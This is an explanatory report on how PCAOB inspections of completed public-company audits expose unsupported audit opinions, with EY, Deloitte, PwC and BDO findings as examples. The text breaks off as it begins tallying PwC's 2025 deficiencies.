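# PCAOB inspections of completed audits as a measure of hidden professional deficiency

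## What an audit is, and why its quality is hard to see

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the firms that audit companies whose securities trade publicly in the United States. Each year its inspectors review the files from a selection of finished audits and report how many lacked the evidence to support the auditor's opinion. The companies that paid for the audits and the investors who relied on them could hardly have noticed these failures. The inspections are therefore one of the few published measures of hidden deficiency in expert work.

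### The auditor's work and the opinion

A public company's managers prepare its accounts, and outside investors use those accounts to decide what its shares are worth. Managers may want the accounts to make the company look better than it is. Federal securities laws dating from the 1930s therefore require a company that sells securities to the public (an issuer) to hire an independent accountant to examine its accounts. Richard Breeden, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), told senators in 2002 that a company can do without a law firm or an underwriter but not without an auditor. His testimony appears in the Senate Banking Committee's report on the bill that created the PCAOB, *Public Company Accounting Reform and Investor Protection Act of 2002* (2002).

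No auditor can check every transaction of a large company, so the auditor works out where the accounts could be materially wrong (by enough to matter to an investor) and gathers evidence there. If a manufacturer's customers owe it $200 million, the auditor might write to some of them to ask what they owe, inspect shipping documents, check for cash received after year-end, and test the managers' estimate of how much customers will never pay.

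The auditor must gather "sufficient appropriate audit evidence", which the PCAOB's *AS 1105* defines in two parts. Sufficiency is the quantity of evidence, and the auditor needs more of it where the risk of error is higher. Appropriateness is the quality of the evidence, meaning its relevance to the point being tested and the reliability of its source. A letter straight from a customer is generally better evidence than a printout from the company's own system. Gathering more evidence does not make up for poor quality, and asking the company's staff is never enough on its own. The auditor records the tests and their results in work papers, which the firm must keep for at least seven years.

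At the end of an audit, the firm signs an opinion. In a clean ("unqualified") opinion under the PCAOB's *AS 3101*, the auditor states that the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's financial position, results and cash flows. The auditor claims only "reasonable assurance" of this, and discloses that the work involved examining evidence "on a test basis". Most of the wording is standard, so two firms that did very different amounts of work can sign almost identical opinions. Auditors of many companies must also describe the matters that required their hardest judgments, but readers learn little from these descriptions about how well the auditors carried out the tests.

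### The separate opinion on internal controls

At many larger issuers, the auditor also gives an opinion on internal control over financial reporting (ICFR). The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019) describes ICFR as the company's procedures for keeping its accounts reliable by guarding against arithmetic errors, misapplied accounting rules and fraud. For example, a finance manager might compare recorded sales with goods shipped each month and investigate any difference.

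This opinion requires separate work, because confirming that the year's sales figure is right does not show whether the manager's review would have caught a wrong one. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the auditor has to understand how transactions reach the books, often by following one from its origin through the company's systems. The auditor then assesses whether each important control would stop or catch a material error if staff operated it as designed, and tests whether they did. Watching the manager do the review provides better evidence than asking about it. Inspecting the resulting documents is better still, and repeating the review is usually best.

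The auditor is looking for a material weakness, roughly a flaw in the controls that could reasonably be expected to let a material error into the accounts. Such a flaw can exist even if no error has occurred, so a company can publish correct accounts and still have ineffective ICFR. Similarly, an auditor can have good evidence about the accounts and far too little about the controls.

### Why the outcome reveals so little

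Economists call services like auditing credence goods. The buyer depends on an expert to decide how much of the service is needed, and cannot judge afterwards how well the expert delivered it. Unlike a diner, who can judge a restaurant by the end of the evening, an audit client knows little more than that the accountants asked questions and signed a report. The seller can therefore be tempted to do too little work, do more than is needed, or overcharge.

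Investors are less able than the client to judge an audit's quality because they see only the signed report. The company being audited also pays the auditor, which the Senate Banking Committee called arguably an inherent conflict.

Waiting does not reveal much about an audit's quality, because most accounts contain no large error for a careless auditor to miss. The usual public sign of a miss is a restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. According to the PCAOB's *Data Points* (2025), serious restatements, which a company must announce in a special SEC filing, were around 3% a year from 2005 to 2024. *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) counts the company-years that such corrections covered and also reports about 3% for fiscal 2005 to 2022 overall. That rate fell from roughly 8.5% at the start of the period to between 1% and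 2% in recent years.

Suppose 3% of accounts are materially wrong when the auditor arrives. A firm that tests nothing and always signs will be right about 970 of every 1,000 clients. A careful firm that catches four in five errors, and has the client fix them before publication, will be right about 994. Over ten audits, the firm that tests nothing has a 74% chance of getting all ten right, and the careful firm has a 94% chance. A client that first thought the two kinds of firm equally likely should, after ten correct opinions in a row, be about 56% confident that its firm is careful.

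The 3% understates the share of accounts that start out wrong, because restatements leave out errors that auditors caught before publication and errors that nobody ever found. Even if the true share were 10%, the firm that tests nothing would still be right nine times in ten.

Nobody knows how many errors stay buried. Doxey and colleagues collect several attempts at an estimate, and they are far apart:

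- Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2024) used the extra scrutiny that fell on one failed audit firm's former clients to infer that 41% of companies were materially misstating their accounts before 2002.
- Zakolyukina (2018) modelled executives' incentives and put the share of chief executives who misstate earnings somewhere between 2% and 22% a year.
- Cade, Gunn and Vandenberg (2025) surveyed executives anonymously. None admitted to accounting fraud when asked directly, but an indirect method of questioning implied that 12.4% had seen it at their company within five years, with a margin of error running from about 1% to 24%.

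Doxey and colleagues themselves suspect that buried errors are fairly uncommon, noting that SEC staff queries about 6,702 company-years of filings led to only 211 apparently related restatements. They also say that an accurate count is impossible, and a range this wide supports this.

An auditor's skill is visible in outcomes, if at all, when the audit is difficult. Aobdia, Siddiqui and Vinelli, in *Heterogeneity in Expertise in a Credence Goods Setting*, studied US audits by the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). Clients whose audit partner specialised in their industry had fewer restatements, but only when the audit was difficult. Clients paid more for a specialist even when the audit was simple.

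### Wrong opinions and unsupported ones

An audit can therefore go bad in two ways. The opinion can be wrong, because the accounts contain a material error and the auditor called them fair. Or it can be unsupported, because the auditor signed without enough evidence, whatever the truth about the accounts. For a clean opinion on the accounts the possibilities are these:

| | Accounts are right | Accounts are materially wrong |
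|---|---|---|
| **Enough evidence** | A sound audit | A wrong opinion despite proper work |
| **Too little evidence** | An unsupported opinion, right by luck | An opinion both unsupported and wrong |

A sound audit can still miss a misstatement, as in the top right cell, because reasonable assurance leaves room for error and auditors need not be experts in spotting forged documents. The bottom left cell, a deficient audit of accurate accounts, matters most here because the deficiency has no visible effect. Nobody restates the accounts, and the client has no reason to complain.

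PCAOB inspectors concentrate on whether the auditor had the evidence to support its opinion, and their most serious kind of finding, a "Part I.A deficiency", essentially means that it did not. The PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections* warns that, unless the inspectors found the opinion itself incorrect, a reported deficiency does not necessarily mean that the company's accounts are wrong or that its controls have an undisclosed weakness.

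The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators argued in 2016 that it is fair to fault an auditor whose opinion turned out to be right. Managers are primarily responsible for the accounts, so errors in them are a better measure of managers' work than of auditors'. A regulator should check whether the auditor did the work that would have exposed an error if there had been one.

Doxey and colleagues argue instead for judging audits by accuracy. (One of the four holds a professorship funded by EY.) They consider an auditor who does no work and is right anyway. They argue that this auditor bothers people because he or she might be wrong next time, so people's concern is still accuracy. They also ran an experiment in which 17 members of audit committees, the board committees that hire auditors, chose between hypothetical audit teams. A team's past accuracy influenced the choices most,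 but its lead over good communication was not statistically significant.

They seem right about what audits are for, but in practice a low error rate across the whole market is hard to interpret. It combines the results of careful and careless audit firms, and it doesn't separate accuracy due to auditing from accuracy due to companies keeping honest books. For any single audit, the file is almost the only evidence of whether the auditor would have caught a problem.

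### From peer review to the PCAOB

Until 2002 accountants mostly checked each other's files. In 1977 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's association, set up a section for firms with public-company clients. The section's main program was peer review. The Public Oversight Board's *Annual Report* (2002) describes this as other accountants testing whether a firm complied with its own quality control system. The Board, whose five members came from outside the profession, oversaw the arrangement.

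The General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, described the weaknesses of the profession's self-regulation in *The Accounting Profession* (2002). The oversight board depended on dues from the firms it oversaw, and its charter capped its budget at $5.2 million. According to the board, the AICPA and one or more of the five largest firms had suggested the cap. The profession's disciplinary bodies had no power to subpoena records or witnesses, and its ethics division put off its investigations until any lawsuit was over. An expert panel had concluded in 2000 that the quality control standards were so general that a firm with weak practices could still get a clean review. The panel proposed that reviewers treat the oversight board, rather than the firm under review, as their client, but the AICPA refused.

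Enron, one of the largest companies in the country, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its earnings. Thousands of employees lost their jobs and much of their retirement savings, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Within weeks, Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, then the fifth-largest accounting firm, announced that it had passed its peer review. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Arthur Andersen's Audit Standards Pass Review* that Deloitte had looked at 240 Andersen audits and found reasonable assurance that the firm's quality controls met professional standards. Deloitte also had criticisms, including of how Andersen documented certain procedures on some audits, according to Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002).

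That result does not prove the review was bad, because Deloitte was judging a firm-wide system, and a decent system can still produce one disastrous audit. But the review was worthless as reassurance to the public. Later in January a House subcommittee held a hearing titled *Destruction of Enron-Related Documents by Andersen Personnel* (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2002), and by the end of the summer Andersen had given up auditing public companies.

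People still disagree about what went wrong inside Andersen. Demetrios Logothetis, the PCAOB's new chairman and a former EY partner, blamed the firm's quality controls in a talk reported in *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Plans Overhaul of Audit Inspections to Protect Investors* (Ho, 2026). He said Andersen's technical experts gave the partner in charge the correct accounting, but the partner was free to ignore them. Morrison (2004), in *Rush to judgment*, argued that critics condemned Andersen before the facts were in, and that the facts did not support their verdict.

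Congress acted before that argument was settled. The Public Oversight Board had voted in January 2002 to dissolve itself. Paul Volcker, the former Federal Reserve chairman, told the Senate Banking Committee that self-regulation had been unsatisfactory, and other witnesses urged the committee to stop leaving inspections to rival firms. President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on July 30 (Congressional Research Service, *Corporate Accountability*, 2002).

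The Act created the PCAOB as a nonprofit corporation under the SEC's supervision. The SEC appoints its five members, only two of whom come from accountancy, and approves its budget and rules. It is funded mainly by a fee on public companies, scaled to their market value. Witnesses had told the committee that earlier attempts at oversight ran into trouble when their voluntary funders stopped paying. Audit firms cannot cut off the PCAOB's funding in this way.

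A firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit public companies. Most of the board's leverage comes from this requirement, because a firm that loses its registration can no longer do those audits. The PCAOB also writes the auditing standards, investigates violations, fines firms and bars individuals. It can compel a firm to hand over its work papers, but it can only request documents from the firm's client unless the SEC issues a subpoena.

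The U.S. Code's *Inspections of registered public accounting firms* requires the PCAOB to inspect every year each firm that regularly audits more than 100 issuers, and other firms at least once every three years, though the PCAOB may change these intervals by rule. The PCAOB, not the firm, chooses which audits to review. According to the PCAOB's *Investor Bulletin* (2025), more than 1,600 firms worldwide are registered, and inspectors visited just over 230 of them in 2024, reviewing a little over 900 audits.

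## How the regulator chooses audits and re-examines them

The PCAOB's 2025 inspection of EY covered audits for fiscal years that mostly ended in 2024. For a client with a December 2024 year-end, EY would usually have signed its opinion early in 2025. The PCAOB inspects such audits from April to August, according to slides by its staff. It published the findings in *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026) on July 22, 2026, nearly 19 months after that client's year-end.

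The PCAOB has more than 500 inspectors and reviews over 900 audits each year. That allows at most about 29 weeks of one inspector's time per audit, and the true figure must be lower because inspectors also examine firms' quality controls and write the reports. In a statement on the 2026 budget, a PCAOB board member said that the people who lead and staff inspection teams have decades of relevant experience, but did not say how many hours they spend on each audit.

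### Choosing the audits

EY audits roughly 1,550 issuers. (The PCAOB does not give the total, but it reports that 62 issuers made up about 4% of it, so the number could be anywhere from 1,400 to 1,800.) Inspectors reviewed 64 of these audits in 2025, or about one in 25. They also reviewed 64 at Deloitte, according to the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), and chose them in the same proportions:

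| Firm and inspection year | Risk-based | Random | Target team | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EY 2023 | 43 | 10 | 6 | 59 |
| EY 2024 | 48 | 12 | 4 | 64 |
| EY 2025 | 48 | 12 | 4 | 64 |
| Deloitte 2023 | 42 | 10 | 4 | 56 |
| Deloitte 2024 | 48 | 12 | 3 | 63 |
| Deloitte 2025 | 48 | 12 | 4 | 64 |

Three-quarters of the 2025 selections were risk-based. Inspectors chose these audits mainly because they thought the accounts were more likely than most to contain a material misstatement, often in an area that is hard to audit. NACD Northern California's *A Candid Conversation with a PCAOB Board Member* summarizes how board member George Botic described the method to a group of company directors. Inspectors use economic analysis, industry trends and outliers among the companies to decide which files to look at first, and then add a random component.

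The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021) has more detail on what counts as risk. (The Center is a policy group affiliated with the accountants' professional association.) The factors include:

- the company's industry and market value, and whether it has significant operations in emerging markets
- the accounting problems that the auditor was likely to meet
- the firm's results in earlier PCAOB inspections and in its own internal reviews
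- the inspection history of the partners who run the audits

Inspectors also change their focus as conditions change. In 2024 they emphasised audits of regional banks, companies going through mergers, technology companies with complex revenue, holders of commercial property debt that might have lost value, and companies with large holdings of digital assets, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025).

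"Risk" here covers both the difficulty of auditing the client and doubts about the auditor. Inspectors might select an audit because the client bought a competitor that year, or because the partner did badly in a previous inspection. The reports on EY and Deloitte list the general criteria but give no weights and do not explain why inspectors picked any particular audit. The PCAOB warns that its selections are not a representative sample of a firm's audits.

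The PCAOB selects some audits at random to make its inspections less predictable. At the firms it inspects every year, random selections rose from 15% of all selections in 2018 to 22% in 2019, according to the Center for Audit Quality, and were between 16% and 21% from 2022 to 2024. But EY had only 12 random selections among its 1,550 clients. If every client were equally likely to be selected, which the PCAOB does not specify, a given EY client would be randomly selected about once in 130 years. A partner with an ordinary, uncomplicated client has little reason to expect an inspection.

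The target team makes the last few selections. The PCAOB set up this group of inspectors in 2019 to study a current risk or topic across several firms. In 2025 the team looked at work that firms had sent to offshore service centers, audits in which the firm took part but was not the lead auditor, and tests of cash flow statements and certain disclosures. Its topics in 2024 included biotech startups and how auditors assess a company's use of artificial intelligence. Because these reviews concentrate on the chosen topic, they differ from reviews of audits selected for risk.

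The method of selection may soon change. Logothetis, the PCAOB's chairman, wants inspectors to use each firm's internal assessments to identify risky clients, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). He said this could mean inspecting more audits. In August, the PCAOB (2026) posted discussion slides in which staff explored a related idea for a council of outside advisers. Inspectors would first judge how risky a firm is, partly from its quality controls. They would then review 10 to 25 audits at a lower-risk large firm or 25 to 60 at a higher-risk one, plus some extra audits chosen for their risk. The slides are not board policy, and staff were still asking the council whether selections should be mainly risk-based or mainly random.

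A firm knows things about its clients that outsiders can't see, so its own risk assessments should help inspectors find weak audits. Using them would also give the firm some indirect influence over which audits are inspected, because inspectors who trust its ratings will be less likely to select the audit of a client it wrongly rates as safe. Random selection would still reach such clients, which is a good reason to keep choosing a substantial share of audits at random under any new system.

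### Choosing what to read

Inspectors usually review only selected "focus areas" of an audit, which are particular accounts or procedures. They favour areas that are complex, large or prone to error, and areas where they have often found problems before. The main exception is the audit of a very small company, which inspectors may review in full, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2019).

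Inspectors choose revenue far more often than any other area. In 2025 they examined revenue and related accounts in 42 of the 64 EY audits and 51 of the 64 Deloitte audits. Inventory came next, at 20 and 22. They examined goodwill (the premium a company pays when it buys another) and other intangible assets in 14 EY audits and 15 Deloitte audits. Inspectors therefore did not read the inventory work in most of the audits, although some of those clients would have had little or no inventory.

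Of the 64 EY audits, 59 also included an opinion on internal controls, so an inspector reviewing the revenue work in one of those 59 would look at the auditor's tests of the company's own checks as well as the tests of the sales figures.

To vary what they review each year, inspectors also choose some "non-traditional" focus areas. These differ by firm and tend to be areas that inspectors have seldom reviewed or where the firm has had no recent criticism. Many are fairly routine. The PCAOB reports that inspectors found a deficiency in 14% of such areas in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, mostly in accruals (costs incurred but not yet paid), debt, equity and expenses. PCAOB staff expected all of these deficiencies to be classed as Part I.A, the most serious kind.

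### What the firm knows in advance

The firm cannot limit or influence which audits or audit areas the PCAOB selects, according to the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*. The Center for Audit Quality explains that the PCAOB does tell the firm before the inspection which audits it will review and which aspects it plans to focus on, and asks for information about them.

PCAOB inspectors generally choose from a firm's most recently completed audits, so a partner still working on an audit does not know whether they will review it. But the partner can make a good guess at which parts they would review. The PCAOB publishes its priorities for each year's inspections, and its reports on each firm show how often inspectors reviewed revenue, so a firm that wanted to prepare for inspection would know where to put its effort.

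Notice of an inspection is less of a problem because the auditors can no longer rewrite the file. PCAOB rules give them a limited time to assemble the final version, and inspectors can start as soon as the firm tells them the file is ready. Most inspections take place within seven months of the audit report. A few come much later, sometimes because inspectors deliberately pick an older audit to be unpredictable.

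### From the work papers to the draft report

For each focus area, inspectors read the work papers and interview members of the audit team. They check whether the team followed the auditing standards, how it dealt with possible corrections to the accounts, and whether it noticed any important departure from accounting rules. They may also interview the chair of the client's audit committee about matters such as how often the auditor and the committee talked and what they said about difficult estimates. In 2020 inspectors spoke to nearly 300 chairs, according to the Center for Audit Quality. They do not otherwise communicate with the client.

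Suppose that an audit team used a sales report from the client's computer system to choose which transactions to test, and the inspectors can find no sign that anyone checked that the report was complete. The PCAOB describes what happens next:

1. The inspectors discuss the matter with the firm. The team may point to a work paper that the inspectors missed, or explain that another test covered the same risk. The inspectors may ask for more documents.
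2. If they still see a potential deficiency, they set it out in a written notice called a comment form.
3. The firm may reply in writing. It could argue, for example, that the report played only a minor part in the audit.
4. The PCAOB considers the reply and decides whether the matter belongs in the inspection report.
5. Staff write a draft report, which goes through internal review and then to the firm for a response.

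In principle, then, an inspector's error can be caught at several points before publication. Botic told the directors that a finding passes through multiple levels of internal review. The PCAOB slides also describe a pilot, due in June 2026, of AI assistants that help staff with comment forms and with evaluating quality controls.

A firm may have fixed a problem by the time the draft arrives, for example by going back to test the sales report and finding no errors. This does not remove the finding, because a Part I.A deficiency concerns the evidence the firm had when it signed the opinion. Before the fix, investors who relied on the opinion were relying on a check the firm had not made.

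### Work that the auditor did not record

Inspectors learn about an audit mainly from its documentation, so documentation rules largely determine what they can detect. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1215*, the work papers must contain enough for an "experienced auditor" with no previous connection to the audit to understand what the team did and when, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. An experienced auditor is someone with a reasonable understanding of auditing who has studied the company's industry and the relevant accounting issues. The work papers must also show who did the work and who reviewed it.

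The standard requires an auditor who checks a sample of invoices to record enough to identify them. For example, the auditor could write that the sample began with invoice 452 in a particular sales journal and included every 40th invoice after that. The file must also contain significant information that contradicts the auditor's final conclusion, and a record of any disagreement within the team about the final conclusion on a significant matter. Without such a rule, a team could leave out contrary evidence and disagreements, and the inspectors would see a more consistent case than the auditors did.

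Auditors sometimes tell inspectors that they did a test but failed to write it down. In 2003 the PCAOB proposed a rule, borrowed from a California law, under which missing documentation would create a presumption that the auditor did not do the work. The auditor could overcome the presumption only with other persuasive evidence, and an oral explanation would not be enough. An appendix to the PCAOB's *AS 1215* describes the objections. Some people feared that courts would adopt the presumption as a rule of evidence in lawsuits. Others said that if oral explanations did not count, an auditor with no documents could never rebut it. Some also worried that auditors would have to write down every conversation.

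The board dropped the word "presumption" but kept most of the substance. If it appears after the file has closed that the team may not have done some of the work, the auditor must demonstrate with "persuasive other evidence" that the team did enough. An oral explanation can clarify written evidence but cannot replace it. This version of the rule is in force until December 15, 2026, when an amended one takes effect. Auditors do not have to record every conversation or passing thought, but an initialled checklist is generally not enough to show that they carried out a test.

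In the sales report example, the firm might find an email from the week of the audit in which a team member sent a colleague the results of checking the report. The firm could then show that the team did the test, and would need to add to the file. The PCAOB would normally put this documentation lapse in Part I.B, the section for breaches that do not leave the opinion unsupported. In 2025 it reported one such case at EY, which had left relevant work papers out of the final file. If the firm has only the team's recollections, it must treat the test as a possible omission and consider whether to do it now. The inspectors can treat the evidence as missing, and if the gap is serious enough, the audit goes into Part I.A.

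This is harsh on an honest auditor with poor records, but it is hard to see a workable alternative, because a dishonest auditor could give the same explanation. Some of the "missing" work in the findings may therefore be work that the firm did but could not prove, and nobody outside the process can say how much. The PCAOB does not cite AS 1215 for any of the Part I.A deficiencies it reported at EY or Deloitte from 2023 to 2025. It cites the standards on evidence and testing instead, so officially these findings are about the audit work, not the paperwork. But when inspectors write that a firm "did not perform" a test, they are usually inferring this from the lack of an adequate record.

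An audit can look worse than it was if its records are poor, or better if they have been altered. To help prevent alteration, the PCAOB requires firms to close the audit file within 14 days of releasing the audit report, down from 45. After that, nobody may delete anything, and anyone who adds a document must give their name, the date and the reason. The PCAOB says the shorter deadline gives inspectors earlier access and leaves less opportunity for improper alteration. The new deadline does not cover the audits in the 2025 inspection, because it applies at larger firms only to fiscal years that began on or after December 15, 2024, and smaller firms had another year.

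### What inspectors cannot check

PCAOB inspectors mostly re-examine audits, judging the finished work from the record the auditor kept. They are poorly placed to re-perform an audit, which would mean doing the work again from the original sources and comparing the results. Besides the auditor's record, they have whatever the company has published, but the PCAOB acknowledges that they have no direct access to the company's managers or its underlying books and records.

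Suppose an auditor visited a warehouse in December and recorded 10,000 machine parts. An inspector who reads the file in June can ask whether the auditor counted enough of the stock, chose the locations sensibly and followed up on discrepancies. The inspector cannot recount the parts, and would not normally know whether the auditor had miscounted them or had written down the company's number without looking.

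Inspectors are much better at finding some failures than others. They can fairly easily see that a test is missing, or that it could not have worked even if the auditor did it exactly as described. At one Deloitte client in 2025, for instance, inspectors concluded that the sample for testing part of the revenue was too small, which they could judge from the file. If an auditor carries out a reasonable test carelessly but records it well, inspectors will often miss the carelessness.

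The lack of access also explains why inspectors often cannot tell whether an unsupported opinion was wrong. If EY did not test an estimate properly, the inspectors can see that the evidence is insufficient, but they would need the company's records to work out a better estimate. The audit firm can find out more easily because it can go back to its client and do the missing work, which sometimes reveals a real error. In connection with the 2024 inspection of EY, one company restated its accounts, and that company and another revised their reports on internal controls to disclose further material weaknesses. When an inspection leads to new testing, the audit firm does most of it, and the PCAOB may check a sample of that work.

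Audit firms run internal inspection programs, and PCAOB inspectors may sometimes compare their findings on an audit with those of the firm's reviewers. The comparison could show whether the firm's reviewers miss problems that the inspectors catch. But both groups read the same work papers, so it does not help find mistakes that the work papers conceal.

### Three audits that inspectors faulted

In 2025 the PCAOB put three of the 64 EY audits in Part I.A, all three of them risk-based selections. It classified the three opinions as unsupported, but none as incorrect. The PCAOB identifies each company only by a letter and an industry, so shareholders cannot tell from the report that a finding concerns their company.

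#### Issuer A: insurance reserves

Issuer A is a financial company with an insurance business. An insurer has to estimate what it will eventually pay on its policies and record a reserve for that amount. Actuaries calculate the estimate from data on policies and claims. If the data are wrong, the reserve can be wrong even when the actuaries' methods are sound. For example, an insurer whose data leave out one region's claims would set aside too little and overstate its profit.

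As a control for this area, someone at the company reviewed the actuarial valuation. EY chose to test that control, but the PCAOB said EY did not evaluate the specific steps the reviewer took to identify and assess variances in the data. Those steps matter because one reviewer might trace every large difference back to the claims system before signing, while another might glance at the total and sign. An auditor who does not find out what the reviewer did has little basis for concluding that the review would catch a material error.

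An auditor must test a control directly (Center for Audit Quality, 2019), so EY could not fill this gap by citing a reserve that looked right.

The inspectors also found a problem in the audit of the accounts themselves. To test the company's insurance disclosures, EY used schedules that the company had prepared, but it did not test the schedules' accuracy or any controls over it. Comparing a disclosure with an untested schedule shows only that two of the company's documents agree. They will agree even if the company copied a mistake from the schedule into the disclosure.

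#### Issuer B: sales incentives

Issuer B, which belongs to the consumer discretionary sector (non-essential goods and services), offered its customers sales incentives. A company that does this has to subtract the expected cost from its revenue, even before it has paid the customers, and record an accrual for the amount it still owes. If it sells $1 billion of goods and will eventually pay $60 million in incentives, but estimates only $50 million, it overstates its revenue by $10 million.

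EY relied on the company's review of certain accrued incentives, including the budgets for individual customers that went into them. The inspectors found that EY did not evaluate how the reviewers decided whether those budgets were reasonable. They also found that EY did not identify and test any controls over the accuracy and completeness of certain data the reviewers used. Even a diligent reviewer will approve a bad budget if the data leave out some of the customers' purchases.

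EY itself had identified a fraud risk in this area. A manager who needs a little more revenue to meet a target could get it by trimming the incentive budgets, and the change would be easy to defend because the budgets are forecasts. The review ought to stop this kind of adjustment.

The finding concerns only the opinion on internal controls. The PCAOB did not fault EY's evidence for the accounts, so the auditors may well have had good reason to believe the revenue figure. A reader who saw Issuer B counted among the year's "unsupported opinions" could easily assume a more serious failure.

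#### Issuer C: taxes on foreign earnings

Issuer C is an information technology company with subsidiaries abroad. When a foreign subsidiary keeps its profit, the parent may owe tax if it later transfers the money to its own country. The parent normally records a liability for this tax in advance. Accounting rules allow an exception if the parent plans to keep the money invested in the subsidiary indefinitely. Issuer C used the exception for certain subsidiaries and disclosed that it had recorded no liability for the tax on their earnings.

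This treatment depends on what the company actually plans to do. If a subsidiary holds $400 million and bringing it home would cost 5% in tax, the parent avoids recording a $20 million liability by saying that the money will stay where it is. The managers who say this also have a reason to prefer the higher profit that results. An auditor would therefore want stronger evidence, such as the subsidiary's investment budget or cash forecasts showing that the parent can manage without the money.

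According to the PCAOB, EY evaluated the company's evidence of specific reinvestment plans only by asking management about them, and it did not identify and test any controls that addressed those plans. EY therefore lacked support on this point for both of its opinions. The plans may have been genuine, and the company may have been right not to record a liability, but when EY signed, it was relying only on what management had said.

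## What counts as a deficiency, and who decides

The deficiency rate counts only the audits in Part I.A, one of four parts of a PCAOB inspection report and the one where the three EY audits appear. A firm could break auditing rules in dozens of audits and still have a rate of zero if the PCAOB decided that none of the breaches left an audit opinion unsupported.

### The four parts of a report

Part I.A of a PCAOB inspection report lists the audits with unsupported opinions, such as EY's audit of Issuer C. The deficiency has to be "of such significance" that the opinion lacked support, but the PCAOB gives no numerical cut-off. A gap in the evidence for either the opinion on the financial statements or the opinion on internal control is enough, and an audit counts once however many gaps it has.

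Part I.B covers breaches of standards and rules that do not leave an opinion unsupported. In six of 59 EY audits in 2025, for example, EY told the client's audit committee in writing that it had found no "significant deficiencies" (flaws less serious than a material weakness) in the company's controls. The standard does not allow this statement, because an audit of controls is not meant to catch every significant deficiency. Other entries concern letters EY did not send to the committee and forms with wrong information about which other firms had worked on the audit.

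Part I.C covers auditor independence. An auditor who owns shares in a client has a reason to want its accounts to look good. EY told inspectors that its own monitoring had found 105 possible breaches in 12 months, of which 73 were investments in audit clients, and 36 of those involved a member of an audit team. EY concluded that it had remained objective in every case where it was the lead auditor. The inspectors themselves found no breaches at EY. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2026) reports that they found three at PwC. Two clients had bought services that their audit committees had not approved in advance, and one owed PwC fees that were more than a year old. A long list may just mean that a firm is good at catching its own breaches, and the PCAOB warns against comparing firms on the number they report.

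Part II contains criticisms of the firm's quality control system, its firm-wide arrangements for choosing clients, managing and paying partners, supervising audits and checking the results. If inspectors find that several audit teams used company reports without testing them, and trace the habit to the firm's own guidance, the audits could go in Part I.A and the guidance in Part II. The law requires the PCAOB to leave Part II criticisms out of the public version when it first issues a report. They become public only if the firm fails to satisfy the board within 12 months that it has dealt with them. BDO Canada failed to do so, for instance, and the PCAOB published quality control criticisms from a May 2022 report on the firm more than three years later.

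Before 2020, investors saw even less. In a speech published as *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass*, J. Robert Brown, then a PCAOB board member, said the first board decided to publish only the most serious deficiencies in individual audits. The firm heard about lesser ones, but the public either never heard about them or read about them in documents that did not name the firm. The PCAOB added Part I.B in June 2020, when it redesigned its reports on the six largest firms.

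### Three classes within Part I.A

The 2020 redesign also sorted the audits in Part I.A into those with an incorrect opinion, those with multiple deficiencies and those with a single deficiency.

An audit goes into the incorrect-opinion class only if the inspection leads the company to restate its accounts because they were materially wrong, or leads the auditor to withdraw or revise its report on internal controls. The PCAOB (2026) put one BDO audit in this class in 2025. The client, a health care company, planned to dispose of several business units and recorded the losses it expected. For some groups of assets, it valued certain assets at less than zero or recorded a loss larger than the group's entire book value. If a group is on the books at $50 million, the company cannot write off $60 million. BDO had tested the company's review of these figures but did not notice the accounting error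 or that the review had not worked as designed. The company restated its accounts, and BDO changed its opinion on the controls to "adverse", meaning that they were ineffective.

All three EY audits had multiple deficiencies. PwC's audit of Issuer E, an industrial company, is an example of an audit with just one. The company misstated a required disclosure (roughly, the revenue still to come from signed contracts), and PwC did not notice.

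Brown called the system "relatively objective but modest", which seems fair. It counts deficiencies without weighing them. Issuer E's disclosure was wrong, but its audit is in the mildest class. EY's audit of Issuer B is in a more serious class, although the PCAOB had no complaint about the evidence for the company's accounts.

The incorrect-opinion class also omits some faulted audits whose opinions were wrong, because it counts only the wrong opinions that inspections brought to light. PwC's Issuer A had reported its convertible debt (debt that can turn into shares) as a long-term liability, contrary to accounting rules. PwC did not spot the error and had tested no controls that might have caught it. The company later restated its accounts and disclosed a material weakness, but for reasons the PCAOB calls "unrelated to our review". The audit therefore went into the multiple-deficiency class,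 and PwC's official number of incorrect opinions for 2025 is zero.

### What a finding means

Firms and their representatives say that people read too much into Part I.A. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) stresses that a finding does not necessarily mean that the accounts were misstated or that investors received inaccurate information. McGowan made the same point for the Center in *Audit Quality Is More Complex Than One Board's Inspection Data* (2023), drawing on his time as an auditor. When inspectors faulted one of his audits, his team was "stung", gathered more evidence, and found that its opinion could stand unchanged. McGowan argues that the accuracy of companies' accounts is also a key benchmark, and that audit quality is extremely high by this measure.

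Auditing standards leave a lot of room for judgement about how much evidence is enough, and an inspector with hindsight can always ask for more. Lawyers for audit firms complain that inspectors have been too rigid. Kurt Hohl, the SEC's chief accountant, said in December 2025 that a fresh look at the inspection program could help avoid "unnecessary inspection findings".

Brown took the opposite view of how serious these findings are. He said that the deficiencies had to be serious enough that the firm could not provide reasonable assurance that the accounts were free of material misstatement. Investors rely on that assurance, and if the auditor did not have the evidence for it, they did not get what the signed opinion promised, even if the accounts turn out to be fine.

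McGowan's story fits Brown's account fairly well. The team had not gathered enough evidence and had to gather more, and nobody could have been sure beforehand that the new evidence would support the opinion.

The complaint about judgement can be checked roughly against the findings themselves. The PCAOB described 14 deficiencies in the six PwC audits it faulted in 2025:

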